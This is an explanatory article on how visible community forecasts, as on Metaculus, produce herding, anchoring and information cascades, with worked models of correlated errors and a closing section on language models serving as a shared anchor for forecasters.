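# Herding and anchoring on visible community forecasts, and how they make revisions correlated

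## What is a community forecast, and when are its revisions suspicious?

A forecaster opens a question on Metaculus, a website where thousands of people put probabilities on future events. The question is whether something will happen before the end of next year. Before she enters a forecast, the page shows her a community prediction of 20%. The community prediction is the single figure a platform computes from its users' forecasts and displays to them. From the news, she had estimated about 35%, and she now has to decide how much the forecasts of several hundred strangers should change her own. If she moves her stated forecast towards theirs and gives her own information too little weight, she is herding. Whatever she enters then goes into the community prediction that the next visitor sees.

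Economists who publish inflation forecasts are in much the same position, since they usually know the consensus beforehand. Members of expert panels are too, and so are people who worry about risks from AI, who have often read someone else's AI timelines (forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of ability) or p(doom) (a person's stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe) before settling on their own. People often complain that such forecasts stay the same for too long and then move gradually in one direction for months, and they blame copying. Judging this complaint requires some theory about why averaging works and how a good forecast may move.

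### Why an average of many forecasts can be good

Metaculus takes the median of its users' latest forecasts and gives recent ones more weight. Its *FAQ* says the result is accurate because people have separate information and separate biases, which tend to balance out, "provided the whole group is not biased in the same way". In the classic example, which Francis Galton described in 1907, people at a country fair guessed the weight of an ox, and their average guess was close to the truth. *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* says this happens when guesses are independent and scatter evenly around the right answer, so that the errors cancel.

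Standard accounts of crowd wisdom, as Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, set them out, assume that individual errors are uncorrelated and that people are right on average. Relaxing the first assumption shows how much hangs on it. Suppose each forecaster's error has variance σ² and any two people's errors have correlation ρ. The mean of N forecasts then has an error variance of

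σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/N].

When ρ = 0, this is σ²/N, so with a hundred people the typical error is a tenth of one person's. When ρ is positive, the second term in the bracket still shrinks as people join, but the first stays the same.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied this loss, and Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, give their formula for it in terms of people: N forecasters are worth N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ] independent ones. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range of error correlations in human crowds. At 0.1, a hundred forecasters are worth about nine independent ones; at 0.3, about three. A crowd of any size is worth less than 1/ρ. (The formula is for a mean of equally good forecasters, so it fits a weighted median only roughly.)

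Copying pushes ρ up, because whoever copies a number also copies its error. But ρ can be well above zero even when nobody copies. Broomell and Budescu attribute much of the correlation between experts to shared data and similar training. In one study they describe, thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast the number of pages the magazine would sell, each from the same five pieces of information, and their forecasts correlated at 0.60 on average. The study shows how similar people's answers become when they have the same evidence, but the 0.60 can't go straight into the formula because it is a correlation between forecasts, not errors (the forecasts of two people who were always right would correlate perfectly).

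Language models are an extreme case because researchers can design experiments that rule out copying. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) put rough-estimation questions to 15 models, in teams of up to thirty copies of the same model that could not see one another's first answers. After allowing for the error that a model tended to make on each question, they found that the teammates' remaining errors were uncorrelated. But because the copies shared that error, a team of thirty was worth only about 1.1 independent answers. Averaging cut the error by a median of 1.7%, whereas independent answers without a shared error would have cut it by 74–79%. Letting the copies debate shrank the spread within teams by 93% but left the shared error unchanged, so the teams converged with almost no gain in accuracy.

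Spiro found that the human crowd's community prediction had a Brier score of 0.084 on 568 resolved Metaculus questions, far better than the 0.25 earned by answering 50% every time. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 0 or 1, so lower is better. The forecaster who sees the community at 20% therefore has good reason to take it seriously, which is part of the difficulty.

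### How a rational forecast may move

A forecast ought to change when news arrives. It ought not to change in a way that its owner could see coming. The rule behind this is conservation of expected evidence: a rational probability today equals the average of what one expects it to be later. The name comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007), and the rule follows from elementary probability. For a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E that may or may not turn up,

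P(H) = P(H|E) × P(E) + P(H|not E) × P(not E).

The left side is today's probability, and the right side is the average of the two probabilities one might hold after looking, weighted by how likely each is.

Suppose a report due next month will move the 20% on the question page to 50% with probability 0.25, or to 10% with probability 0.75. The average forecast after the report is 0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 10% = 20%, so 20% is the right figure for now. A forecaster who says 20% today but expects, on average, to be at 30% next month should say 30% now.

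The same example guards against a misreading. Three times out of four the forecast will fall, so its direction is fairly predictable. The average move is still zero, because a likely drop of 10 points balances an unlikely rise of 30. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, state the rule informally as the direction of updates being unpredictable, which is slightly too strong; their formal version is about the average. (Mathematicians call a series with this property a martingale.)

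*Predictable updating about AI risk* (Joe Carlsmith, 2023) describes a pattern that may break the rule. When a company releases a new AI model, many people who had not been worried about AI try it and become much more worried. That makes sense if the model surprised them. But someone who already expected models to keep improving, and who can foresee being more alarmed by the next one, should raise their estimate of the risk now.

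The rule assumes that nothing will damage the person's beliefs in the meantime. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Your future self's credences should be unpredictable to you* pointed out that expecting to forget a password by next week is no reason to stop knowing it today. The rule also applies only to a person's own forecast, not to her expectations about other people's forecasts. *Information Validates the Prior*, an economics paper, proves that under certain conditions a rational person expects better information to bring someone else's estimate closer to her own starting view. So it can be consistent for the forecaster at 35% to expect the community prediction to rise from 20%.

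A community prediction doesn't belong to any one person, so the rule for individual forecasts needs a small adjustment. The figure's past movements, which everyone can see, should not predict its future ones. If they do, any visitor could improve on the displayed number by adding the expected move to it.

### Two kinds of correlated revisions

A revision is the change in a forecast of an event from one date to the next. "Correlated revisions" can mean two things, and only one of them is a warning sign.

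Revisions can be correlated across people, with many forecasters moving in the same direction at the same time. Suppose a court ruling on Tuesday makes the event more likely, and two hundred people who read it go from about 20% to about 35% that evening. Nothing is wrong with this, because they all drew the same conclusion from the same news. If 35% is the right response, the expected further change on Wednesday is zero.

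Trending revisions are correlated over time, so one revision predicts the direction of the next and the forecast drifts. Suppose that after the same ruling the community prediction goes to 25% in the first week, 30% in the second and 35% in the third, with no further news. After the first step, an observer who knew the crowd's habits could have predicted the other two, because the crowd was slow to use information that was all available on Tuesday.

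Herding is one possible reason for that. Another is that people come back to a question only every few weeks. The community prediction can even drift when nobody changes their mind, as a worked example in the Metaculus FAQ shows. Alex forecasts 80% throughout, Bailey forecasts 60% and withdraws after the third day, and Cedar joins on the second day with 20%. The community prediction goes from 70% to 60% and then to 50%, only because forecasters join and leave.

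Runs in one direction also happen by chance. If up and down are equally likely and each move is independent of the last, four moves will all go the same way one time in eight, so about 50 of 400 questions with four moves each would show such a run. Other runs result from the structure of the event. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, describe a politician who wins an election only by avoiding a gaffe in every remaining period. With three periods left and an even chance of a gaffe in each, the probability of winning is 1/8. If there is no gaffe, a rational forecast rises to 1/4, then 1/2, then 1. Each rise is correct because the forecast was equally likely to drop to zero at that step.

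The opposite pattern is common on forecasting sites, where many questions ask whether something will happen by a deadline. Suppose an event has a 20% chance of happening within a year, with the same risk in each month that it has not yet happened. A rational forecast falls to about 11% after six quiet months and to just under 2% with one month left. Four times out of five the forecast only falls, and the other time it jumps to 100% when the event happens. An analyst who looked only at the questions still open would therefore find a steady downward drift even though the forecasts were rational.

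Evidence of drift therefore has to come from many questions, including those that ended suddenly. The simplest test multiplies each revision by the one before it and averages the products. For rational forecasts, the average should be about zero. A positive average suggests that people used information late, and a negative one suggests that they overreacted and later corrected themselves. Augenblick and Rabin note that the analyst has to choose a time interval first, and a crowd that shows no drift from day to day may still drift from month to month.

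Their own test avoids that choice. They define movement as the sum of the squared revisions and uncertainty as p(1 − p), where p is the forecast. They prove that for a rational forecaster, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. For the report due next month, the expected movement is 0.25 × 0.3² + 0.75 × 0.1² = 0.03, and uncertainty falls from 0.16 to an average of 0.13, which is also 0.03. Slow updating produces too little movement. A jump from 20% to 50% adds 0.09, but covering the same distance in three equal steps adds only 0.03. A single series of very small moves can never prove that a forecaster updates too slowly, because some rational forecaster could have produced it, as the gaffe example suggests.

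Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than three thousand people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, the forecasts moved about 20% more than the forecasters' gains in certainty justified. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that everybody reacts too slowly, although the median forecast can still move too slowly if individuals overreact at different times.

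### Herding, anchoring, cascades and deference

The forecaster would have entered 35% if the page had shown her no other forecasts, but she sees 20% and enters 25%. The 35% would have been a blind forecast, one made before seeing anyone else's number. Metaculus hides the community prediction for a while when a question opens so that the earliest forecasts are blind. Several things could explain why she enters 25% instead of 35%, and people discussing forecasting often don't distinguish them.

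Herding means that she moved her stated number towards other people's and gave too little weight to her private information, which is whatever she knows or has worked out that the visible aggregate does not yet contain. Anchoring is the pull of a number seen beforehand on a later estimate, whether or not the number is informative. In an information cascade, people rationally follow earlier choices, and their own information stops reaching the group. Deference is deliberately adopting, wholly or partly, the view of someone she thinks knows better. She can defer and still keep track of her independent impression, which is what she would believe if she gave no weight to other people's conclusions. If she had entered 45% in order to stand out, she would have committed the opposite fault to herding, called anti-herding, which is exaggerating her difference from the consensus.

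The move from 35% to 25% doesn't show which of these happened, or even whether she made a mistake. Suppose the crowd's forecast is as informative as nine independent forecasters, each as good as she is, and her error is independent of theirs. Averaging the ten equally gives 21.5%, so by entering 25% she has given her own view more weight than accuracy alone would justify. But if she enters 21.5%, the next visitor sees a community prediction that counts the earlier forecasts twice and contains very little of what she knew.

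## Why would a sensible forecaster copy a number already on display?

Other people's forecasts of an event reflect some of what they know, so moving towards their number usually makes one's own forecast more accurate. That is reason enough to copy, even for someone who cares only about being right. In 1992, two economics papers independently showed that such copying can lead a group to settle on the wrong answer, even when everyone reasons correctly and the group together has more than enough information to find the right one.

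### How a queue of careful people can settle on the wrong answer

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) describes a model in which people choose between two options one after another. Each person has one private clue and sees what everyone before her chose, but not why. Suppose the question is whether an event will happen, and yes and no start out equally likely. Each person's clue points to the right answer two times in three, independently of the others. The people, in order, are Asha, Boris, Clara, Dmitri, Emma and so on. They answer only yes or no, want only to be right, and toss a coin if the evidence is evenly balanced.

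Asha has only her own clue, so she follows it. Boris can therefore work out her clue from her answer. If his own clue agrees with hers, he gives the same answer. If it disagrees, the two clues cancel out and he tosses a coin.

Suppose Asha and Boris have both said yes, and Clara's clue points to no. She knows that Asha's clue pointed to yes. Boris's probably did too, although he may have had a no and tossed a coin. Two yeses in a row are two and a half times as likely if the event will happen as if it won't, while Clara's clue is only twice as likely if it won't. Together they give odds of 5 to 4 in favour of yes, so she says yes against her own clue. She would have said yes with the opposite clue too, so Dmitri learns nothing from her answer. He is in the same position she was in, so he also says yes, as does everyone after him, in what is called an information cascade.

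If Asha and Boris disagree, Clara knows that their clues cancelled out. She follows her own, as Asha did, and the process starts again.

The chance of a wrong cascade follows from these rules. Suppose the true answer is yes. Asha and Boris both say yes if both have correct clues (probability 4/9), or if only Asha does and Boris's coin comes up yes (1/9), which makes 5/9. In the same way, they both say no with probability 2/9. In the remaining 2/9 of cases they disagree and the process starts again with Clara. Right cascades therefore outnumber wrong ones by 5 to 2, and the group ends in a wrong cascade with probability 2/7, or about 29%. For clues that are right with probability p, the chance of a right cascade is

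p(p + 1) / [2(1 − p + p²)].

Cascades also start early. After ten answers, the chance that none has begun is about 1 in 1,800.

Asha, who sees nobody else's answer, is right 67% of the time, while the thousandth person in the queue, who has seen 999 answers, is right 71% of the time. If people showed one another their clues instead of their answers, the majority of the first 101 clues would be wrong less than 0.1% of the time.

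Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, gives a starker example. A hundred people choose in turn between restaurants A and B. They all know that A has a 51% chance of being better, and each also has a private tip, all equally reliable. Ninety-nine of the tips favour B, but the one person whose tip favours A chooses first, and she goes to A. The second person's tip cancels hers, which leaves only the 51%, so he goes to A too. He would have done so whatever his tip was, so the third person learns nothing from his choice and faces the same decision he did. All one hundred people end up at A. If the second person had followed his own tip, the third would have counted two tips for B against one for A, and everyone else would have gone to B.

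Banerjee calls the harm that a copier does to the people behind him a "herd externality". It can be so large that people who did not yet know their place in the queue might all agree to stop the first few from seeing one another's choices.

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch point out that a cascade can form even if people see only the difference between the number of yeses and noes, so a displayed total would be enough. Who goes first also matters a lot. If Asha's clue were right 68% of the time and everyone else's two-thirds of the time, Boris would copy her whatever his own clue was, and so would everyone after him. The group would then be right only 68% of the time, because it would be using one clue. Cascades are also easy to break, however many people have joined, because they rest on only a couple of clues. One public report can be enough to make people use their own information again,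 even if the report is less reliable than a single private clue.

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, tested the theory with two urns. Each person saw a private draw from one of the urns, then publicly predicted which urn it came from and earned money if correct. When the early predictions agreed, so that it was rational to follow them, cascades formed in most rounds. Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, doubted that people were reasoning as the theory assumes. In their own experiment, they found little support for rational updating, and the simple rule of following one's own draw explained the choices much better. Someone who always follows their own draw never joins a cascade, so people may be less prone to cascades than the model predicts.

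### Why strict cascades should be rare among numerical forecasts

Asha and the others could only say yes or no, but a forecaster on Metaculus enters a probability. Suppose everyone in the queue does that and nothing else changes. Asha's clue points to yes, so she says 67%. Boris's clue also points to yes, so he says 80%. Clara's clue points to no, so she says 67%. If her clue had pointed to yes, she would have said 89%, so Dmitri can work out her clue from her number and add his own. Each forecast therefore combines every clue so far, and the group approaches the truth as fast as it would if all the clues were public.

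The main limit on the cascade model is that cascades do not occur when even a small change in what someone believes changes what they do, as Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues say in a later review, *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021). Forecasters can adjust a number by small amounts, so a strict cascade, in which people's own information has no effect on what they state, should be rare among numerical forecasts.

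Rounding can bring cascades back. The review considers people who must choose from a menu of evenly spaced probabilities and are penalized by the squared distance between their pick and the outcome, as with the Brier score. If each clue is right only 51% of the time, a menu of 49 probabilities works no better than a menu of three. A single clue moves a person from 50% to 51%, but the nearest option is still 50%, so everyone picks 50% and nobody learns from anyone else's pick. Adding options helps when clues are stronger. If they are right 70% of the time, going from three options to five cuts the typical error of the group's final forecast from 0.5 to less than 0.2. Something similar could happen on a question page where people round to the nearest 5%, because a visitor whose private information justified a two-point change would enter the number already on display.

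A median also hides part of what people enter. If several hundred people have forecast and the median is 20%, a new entry of 35% will usually raise it by the same small amount as one of 90%. Later visitors who see only the median can learn which side of 20% the new forecast was on, but not how far away it was. They would learn much more from the forecast itself, but less in a cascade.

In *On the Robustness of Herds*, Chari and Kehoe (2002) consider a similar objection about investors, who can choose how much to invest, not just whether to. They argue that herding can still occur if people can also choose when to act. Forecasters can choose when to act too, but a stated probability shows what someone believes more directly than an investment does.

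### When people count copies as evidence

The group that stated probabilities found the truth because everyone understood what the earlier numbers contained. Clara had to realise that Boris's 80% already included Asha's clue. Eyster and Rabin (2010), in *Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings*, studied naive inference, in which people like Clara miss this and treat each earlier forecast as if it were based only on that person's own information.

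The effect is easiest to see in odds, because we combine independent pieces of evidence by multiplying. A clue for yes doubles the odds and a clue for no halves them. Asha's 67% is odds of 2 to 1, and Boris's 80% is 4 to 1. Clara, whose clue points to no, should halve Boris's odds and say 67%. If she is naive, she multiplies Asha's 2 by Boris's 4 before halving, and says 80%. The table continues the sequence with two more people whose clues point to no.

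| Forecaster | Private clue | Forecast if everyone reasons correctly | Forecast if everyone is naive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | Yes | 67% | 67% |
| Boris | Yes | 80% | 80% |
| Clara | No | 67% | 80% |
| Dmitri | No | 50% | 94% |
| Emma | No | 33% | 99.6% |

By Emma's turn, three of the five clues point to no, yet she is almost certain of yes. Without knowing it, she has counted Asha's clue eight times and Boris's four times. Each new forecaster counts Asha's clue twice as many times as the one before.

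Eyster and Rabin simulated such queues with clues that ranged from worthless to almost conclusive. In about 11% of the naive queues, the tenth person gave the true answer a probability of 5% or less, compared with 0.2% of the rational ones. As the queues grew longer, the naive forecasters became completely confident, and in about one queue in nine they were confident of the wrong answer.

A rational person can't often be very sure of a wrong answer. If two answers start out equally likely, the chance that a rational person becomes 99% confident of the wrong one is at most 1 in 99. Wrong cascades are common in the yes-or-no model, but someone who saw only the answers people gave would never be more than 71% sure that the cascade was right.

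Naive forecasts also break conservation of expected evidence. They tend to move further from 50% because later people recount evidence the number already includes, so an observer who knew this could predict the direction of the next revision.

Forecasters who return to a question don't necessarily correct the mistake. Eyster and Rabin also modelled three people who take turns forever and get a new clue each time. Any of them could learn the truth by ignoring the other two, but all three may become certain of the wrong answer.

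On a question page, a forecaster might make this mistake by treating everyone who contributed to the community prediction as independent. Suppose the forecaster whose own estimate is 35% sees a community prediction of 20% from 300 people. If she treats them as 300 independent forecasters, each as good as she is, she gives her own estimate a weight of 1/301 and enters 20.05%. If she realises that together they are only as informative as about nine independent forecasters, she gives her own estimate a weight of about 1/10 and enters 21.5%.

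Laboratory evidence on whether people make this mistake is mixed. Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker (2018), in *An Experiment on Social Mislearning*, gave each participant a private number and asked for the sum of everyone's numbers so far. Participants answered in turn and saw all the earlier entries, so the right method was to add their own number to the latest entry. Three-quarters did this. The other quarter counted some information more than once, which led to too much imitation and small losses.

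*Information Redundancy Neglect versus Overconfidence* (Angrisani, Guarino and colleagues, 2021) used a task closer to forecasting. People took turns stating what they believed a good was worth, after seeing a private signal and the earlier statements. The results fitted a model in which people trust their own signals too much, not one in which they count other people's signals repeatedly. This overconfidence can help a crowd, because people who overrate their own information keep revealing it to others. In both experiments, though, people could see the individual statements in order. It is easier to work out what information each statement already contains from that sequence than from a single median.

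### Reputation and the wish to stay close to others

An economist at a bank wants to be right, but she also wants her employer and clients to think she is good at her job. David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein modelled this kind of motive in 1990. As Banerjee describes their model, everyone gets a signal, but some signals are worthless and nobody can tell whether their own is one of them. People are rewarded for convincing someone else that they are right. Agreeing with an earlier forecaster can then look like a sign of ability, because people with good information tend to reach the same conclusion. It is also safer, because a mistake everyone made doesn't single anyone out. This kind of herding can happen with only two people. It should matter most where forecasters publish under their own names and depend on the work for their careers, and least for anonymous users of a website.

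Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin published a more general model in 2002, in which people want to be near one another's forecasts for whatever reason. Each forecaster has a private estimate x and sees a public estimate y, such as last quarter's consensus. She wants to keep two things small: her expected squared error, which has weight 1 − r, and her average squared distance from the other forecasts, which has weight r. If r is zero, she cares only about accuracy. All the forecasters submit at the same time, so each has to guess where the others will be. Satopää, Jia and Keppo, in slides on an extension of the model, give her best forecast as

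[(1 − r)τₓ × x + τᵧ × y] / [(1 − r)τₓ + τᵧ],

where τₓ and τᵧ are the precisions of the two estimates (one divided by the variance of their errors). If the estimates are equally precise and r is zero, each gets half the weight. If r is 0.5, the public estimate gets two-thirds. It gets more than accuracy justifies because everyone can see it, which makes it the best guide to where the others will be.

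An imprecise public estimate can therefore be worse than none. Suppose r is 0.75 and the public estimate is a tenth as precise as each private one. The formula implies that a typical forecast then has a squared error about a third larger than it would with no public estimate. With the same r, the public estimate increases the error unless it is at least half as precise as a private one.

*Herding in Probabilistic Forecasts* (Jia, Keppo and Satopää, 2023) extended the model to people who report a whole probability distribution, as many economists do in surveys about inflation. In this version, a forecaster worries about how badly her distribution would do if the others were right. She can herd by moving the centre of her distribution towards the public estimate, and also by widening the distribution so that it won't do too badly wherever the others' forecasts are.

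In an example from the slides, a forecaster's private estimate is 0, the public estimate is 1 and half as precise, and r is 0.75. Without herding, she would report a distribution centred on 0.33 with a variance of 0.67, but herding moves the centre to 0.67 and raises the variance to 1.56. Herding of this kind makes forecasts too alike in location and too wide, whereas naive inference makes them too alike and too confident, so the reported uncertainty may help to tell the two apart. The damage from poor public information also seems to disappear in this model, since Satopää and colleagues' numerical results suggest that more precise information, public or private, always makes a typical distribution more accurate.

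Jia and colleagues fitted the model to surveys by the European Central Bank and the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. They estimated that the forecasters put an average of about 19% of their effort into being similar to one another (r of about 0.19). Herding increased from 1999 to 2007, dropped sharply during the financial crisis and then rose until 2019.

These estimates depend heavily on the model. Satopää and colleagues tested how well it predicted forecasts they had left out of the fitting. It beat a model without herding on only 45% of the 471 European tasks and 56.5% of the 232 American ones, although the average likelihood ratio favoured herding in both surveys. The method also treats wider distributions from people with unusual central estimates as a sign of herding, but these people might simply be less sure because they find themselves far from the consensus.

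### Scores that pay for copying

A scoring rule can encourage copying even if it rewards nothing but accuracy. If the true probability of an event is q and someone forecasts f, her expected Brier score is

q(1 − q) + (f − q)².

She can't change the first term, so she does best by getting as close to q as possible. Suppose again that the crowd is worth nine independent forecasters as good as she is, and that her own error has variance σ². The expected value of the second term is σ² if she enters her own estimate, σ²/9 if she copies the crowd, and σ²/10 if she combines the two in the best way. Copying therefore gets her about 99% of the possible improvement. If her own estimate took a week of research, combining it with the crowd's improves her expected score by only σ²/90 compared with copying, which takes a few seconds.

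A user who always copied the community prediction would do well on Metaculus's Baseline score, although the site hides the prediction for a period, which limits this somewhat. The incentive to copy would be much weaker under a score that rewarded only improving on the crowd.

*Phase coexistence in a forecasting game* (Curty and Marsili, 2006) models a large group in which everyone faces this choice. Each person either does research, which gives the right answer with probability p, or copies the majority view of a few others chosen at random. While there are few copiers, they do better than the researchers, because a majority of several people is right more often than one person. This attracts more copiers until almost nobody does research. Nearly everyone then gives the same answer, which is wrong as often as a single researcher's would be, or 45% of the time if p is 0.55.

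The same thing happened in Curty and Marsili's version with numerical forecasts. When about 98% of people copied, the group's average forecast typically missed the outcome by five to ten times the spread between individual forecasts. They note that an earlier study found something similar among analysts who forecast company earnings. But people in the model must either do research or copy, whereas real forecasters can combine the two, so the model probably exaggerates the loss.

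Contests can encourage anti-herding, where forecasters deliberately move away from the consensus. Suppose a hundred people all believe that an event has a 20% chance of happening, and a prize goes to whoever makes the most accurate forecast, with ties sharing it. If they all enter 20%, each gets a hundredth of the prize. Someone who enters 19% instead will win all of it if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks is 80% likely. Even entering 21% would give her a 20% chance of winning. Either number is a slightly worse forecast than 20%, but gives her a much larger expected share of the prize.

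## How do anchors, including numbers from language models, pull estimates?

The forecasters in the last section copied others because the others' forecasts contained useful information, or because they benefited from staying close to the group. Anchoring can happen without either reason. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) describes an experiment in which the researchers spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to get a number between 0 and 100. Participants first said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% in the group whose number was 10, and 45% in the group whose number was 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

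An anchor can also come from a person's own unfinished calculation. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 among students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 among those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The students presumably multiplied the first few numbers and adjusted upwards from there, but by far too little, since the answer is 40,320.

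Forecasters may do something similar with events that need several things to happen. In another experiment, people could bet on drawing a red marble once from a bag that was half red, or seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, with the marble put back each time. Most preferred the seven draws, although that bet wins 48% of the time and the single draw wins 50%. Tversky and Kahneman attribute this to people starting from the 90% and not adjusting down far enough.

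### Two explanations, both in trouble

Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start at the anchor and adjust, but stop too soon. In a later version of this idea, people stop at the first value that seems plausible. Someone who finds anything from 25% to 45% plausible would come down from an anchor of 65% and stop at 45%, or go up from 10% and stop at 25%. Mussweiler, Englich and Strack object in *Anchoring effect* that this can't explain why plausible anchors also pull estimates, because someone who starts at a plausible number has no reason to adjust.

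One explanation is that people selectively recall evidence that fits the anchor. Someone asked whether African countries make up more or less than 65% of UN members considers whether the figure might be 65%, and remembers that Africa is a huge continent with more countries than they can name. Those facts are still on their mind when they make their own estimate. In one experiment, Mussweiler and Strack asked people whether the average German car cost more or less than 40,000 marks, or more or less than 20,000. People who had considered the higher price were then quicker to recognise words like "Mercedes" and "BMW", while those who had considered the lower price were quicker to recognise words like "VW". If this explanation is right, a forecaster who sees a community prediction of 20% may find it easier to think of reasons why the event won't happen, so her reasons will be skewed in the same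 direction as her estimate.

Neither explanation has held up well. FORRT, a project that catalogues replications, lists one attempt to repeat the car experiment (Harris and colleagues, 2019), which failed. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, tested the other explanation in four experiments with 898 people. If people adjust step by step, those with less time should end up closer to the anchor, but they did not. In the first experiment, participants estimated the lengths of rivers after a hint that the true length was above or below some number. Estimates averaged about 1,570 km higher with high anchors than with low ones, whether or not people had to hurry. This test was weaker than it looks, because people with a time limit answered about twice as fast but reported feeling hardly any more rushed. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Both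 Insufficient Adjustment and Selective Accessibility Exist in the Anchoring Effect*, argued from eye movements that both processes occur.

### When anchors pull hardest

That anchors pull estimates is much better established than why they do. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results, reports a typical difference of about 0.8 standard deviations between estimates made after high and low anchors. The effect stays large after correcting for unpublished studies that failed to find it, but it seems to be smaller or absent when the anchor is a random number, as it was in the wheel experiment.

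The LessWrong post *is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias* reaches a similar conclusion from individual replications. Anchoring appeared clearly in one with about 5,000 participants, which used ordinary estimation questions such as the population of Chicago. Results were much less consistent for irrelevant numbers. In a 2003 experiment, students considered paying the last two digits of their social security number for a product, and those with higher digits then valued it more highly. Two later teams rolled dice in front of participants instead and found no effect. People may assume that a number is informative because an experimenter mentions it, but this can't fully explain the effect. In another social security experiment, about a third of participants believed that their anchors were informative, and the anchors affected them less than the others.

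Anchors matter more when people are unsure. According to the same post, they had a huge effect on estimates of how many babies are born each day but only a small one on estimates of the distance from San Francisco to New York, which people knew more about. In 11 experiments with 3,552 people, *Noise Increases Anchoring Effects* found stronger anchoring for larger quantities, where the range of plausible answers is wider. *50 Years of Anchoring*, an earlier version of the meta-analysis, includes a study of 1,968 people in which knowledge also weakened anchoring.

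General expertise may not prevent anchoring, however. Mussweiler and colleagues describe an experiment in which trial judges, with more than 15 years' experience on average, read about the same rape case and a sentencing demand from a computer science student playing the prosecutor. Judges who considered a demand for 34 months gave sentences almost 8 months longer than those who considered one for 12 months. A judge may know the law very well and still find a wide range of sentences reasonable. Questions about the distant future have a similarly wide range of reasonable answers, which is one reason to expect well-known people's AI timelines to act as anchors.

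The question itself can supply the anchor. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 2%. In a follow-up survey, it asked people from the same sample to fill in the X in "1 in X", after showing them ten examples, including the 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning. The median was 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. The examples may have pulled the second set of answers down, but the percentage format may also have pulled the first set up, because people seldom think of answers far below 1%. The follow-up changed the answer format and added the examples at the same time, so the comparison can't separate their effects or show which answer is better.

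Surveys of AI researchers have a milder version of this problem. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) asked some researchers for the year by which a milestone would have a given probability of happening, such as 50%, and others for the probability that it would happen by a given year. The two forms are logically equivalent, but the form affected the answers to every prediction question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes a later survey that again gave each form to half the respondents. The years and probabilities printed in the questions may have acted as anchors, but other differences in wording could also explain why the answers differed.

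### Why people also ignore good advice

If a spin of a wheel can move an estimate by 20 points, one might expect a well-informed forecast to take over completely. Experiments on advice find the opposite. Typically, a person makes an estimate, sees someone else's and then has a chance to revise. The weight that she gives to the advice is

(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate),

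so it is 0 if she ignores the advice and 1 if she adopts it. If the adviser is as good as she is and their errors are independent, the best weight is 0.5. On average, people give advice a weight of only about 0.3 to 0.4. Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger, who named this pattern egocentric discounting in 2000, suggested that people know the reasons for their own opinion but not the reasons for the adviser's.

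These results conflict less than they seem to, because in both kinds of experiment people move roughly a third of the way towards the number they see. The wheel's two numbers were 55 points apart and moved the median by 20 points, or 36% of the gap. The prosecutors' demands were 22 months apart and moved sentences by almost 8 months, also about 36%. The two kinds of experiment measure slightly different things, but a third is too much weight for a number from a wheel, which deserves none, and too little for an equally good stranger's estimate, which deserves half. The shortfall is larger with a crowd worth nine such strangers, where the forecaster at 35% would enter 30% instead of 21.5%.

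Whether people make their own estimate before they see an outside number probably matters too. In advice experiments they usually do, so their own number may be the anchor. In anchoring experiments, the outside number comes first, and many participants have never thought about the question. On Metaculus, someone who has already researched a question is therefore more likely to give the community prediction too little weight. Anchoring on the community prediction is a greater risk for a visitor who knows little about the subject and sees the number before thinking about the question.

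### Language models as a shared anchor

Forecasters can now ask a language model for a second opinion. If thousands of them ask the same few models, they may get the same anchor even if they never see one another's forecasts.

This can make a crowd worse while making everyone in it better. Suppose each person in a very large crowd has an error variance of σ², and any two people's errors have a correlation of 0.1. They all consult a model that is as accurate as one of them, with an error independent of theirs, and each moves a third of the way towards its answer. A typical person's squared error falls by 44%, from σ² to

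(4/9 + 1/9) × σ² ≈ 0.56σ².

The squared error of the crowd's average rises by 56%, from 0.1σ² to

(4/9 × 0.1 + 1/9) × σ² ≈ 0.16σ².

The model's error hardly matters in one person's forecast, but it doesn't cancel out across the crowd when everyone's forecast contains part of it. Whether the model helps the crowd depends on how independent people's errors were before they saw its number. If those errors had a correlation above 0.2, the model would help the crowd as well as the individual.

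Using several models would help if their errors differed. Spiro tested this by giving OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro the titles and background descriptions of 568 resolved Metaculus questions. Each model's error on a question was its probability minus the outcome. The errors of GPT-4o and Claude had a correlation of 0.82, and the two pairs that included Gemini had correlations of about 0.75 and 0.74. The average was 0.77. By the formula in the first section, three such models are worth about 1.2 independent ones. The models may have learned some outcomes in training, so Spiro repeated the analysis without the 154 questions that all three had got right with near certainty, and the average correlation was 0.78.

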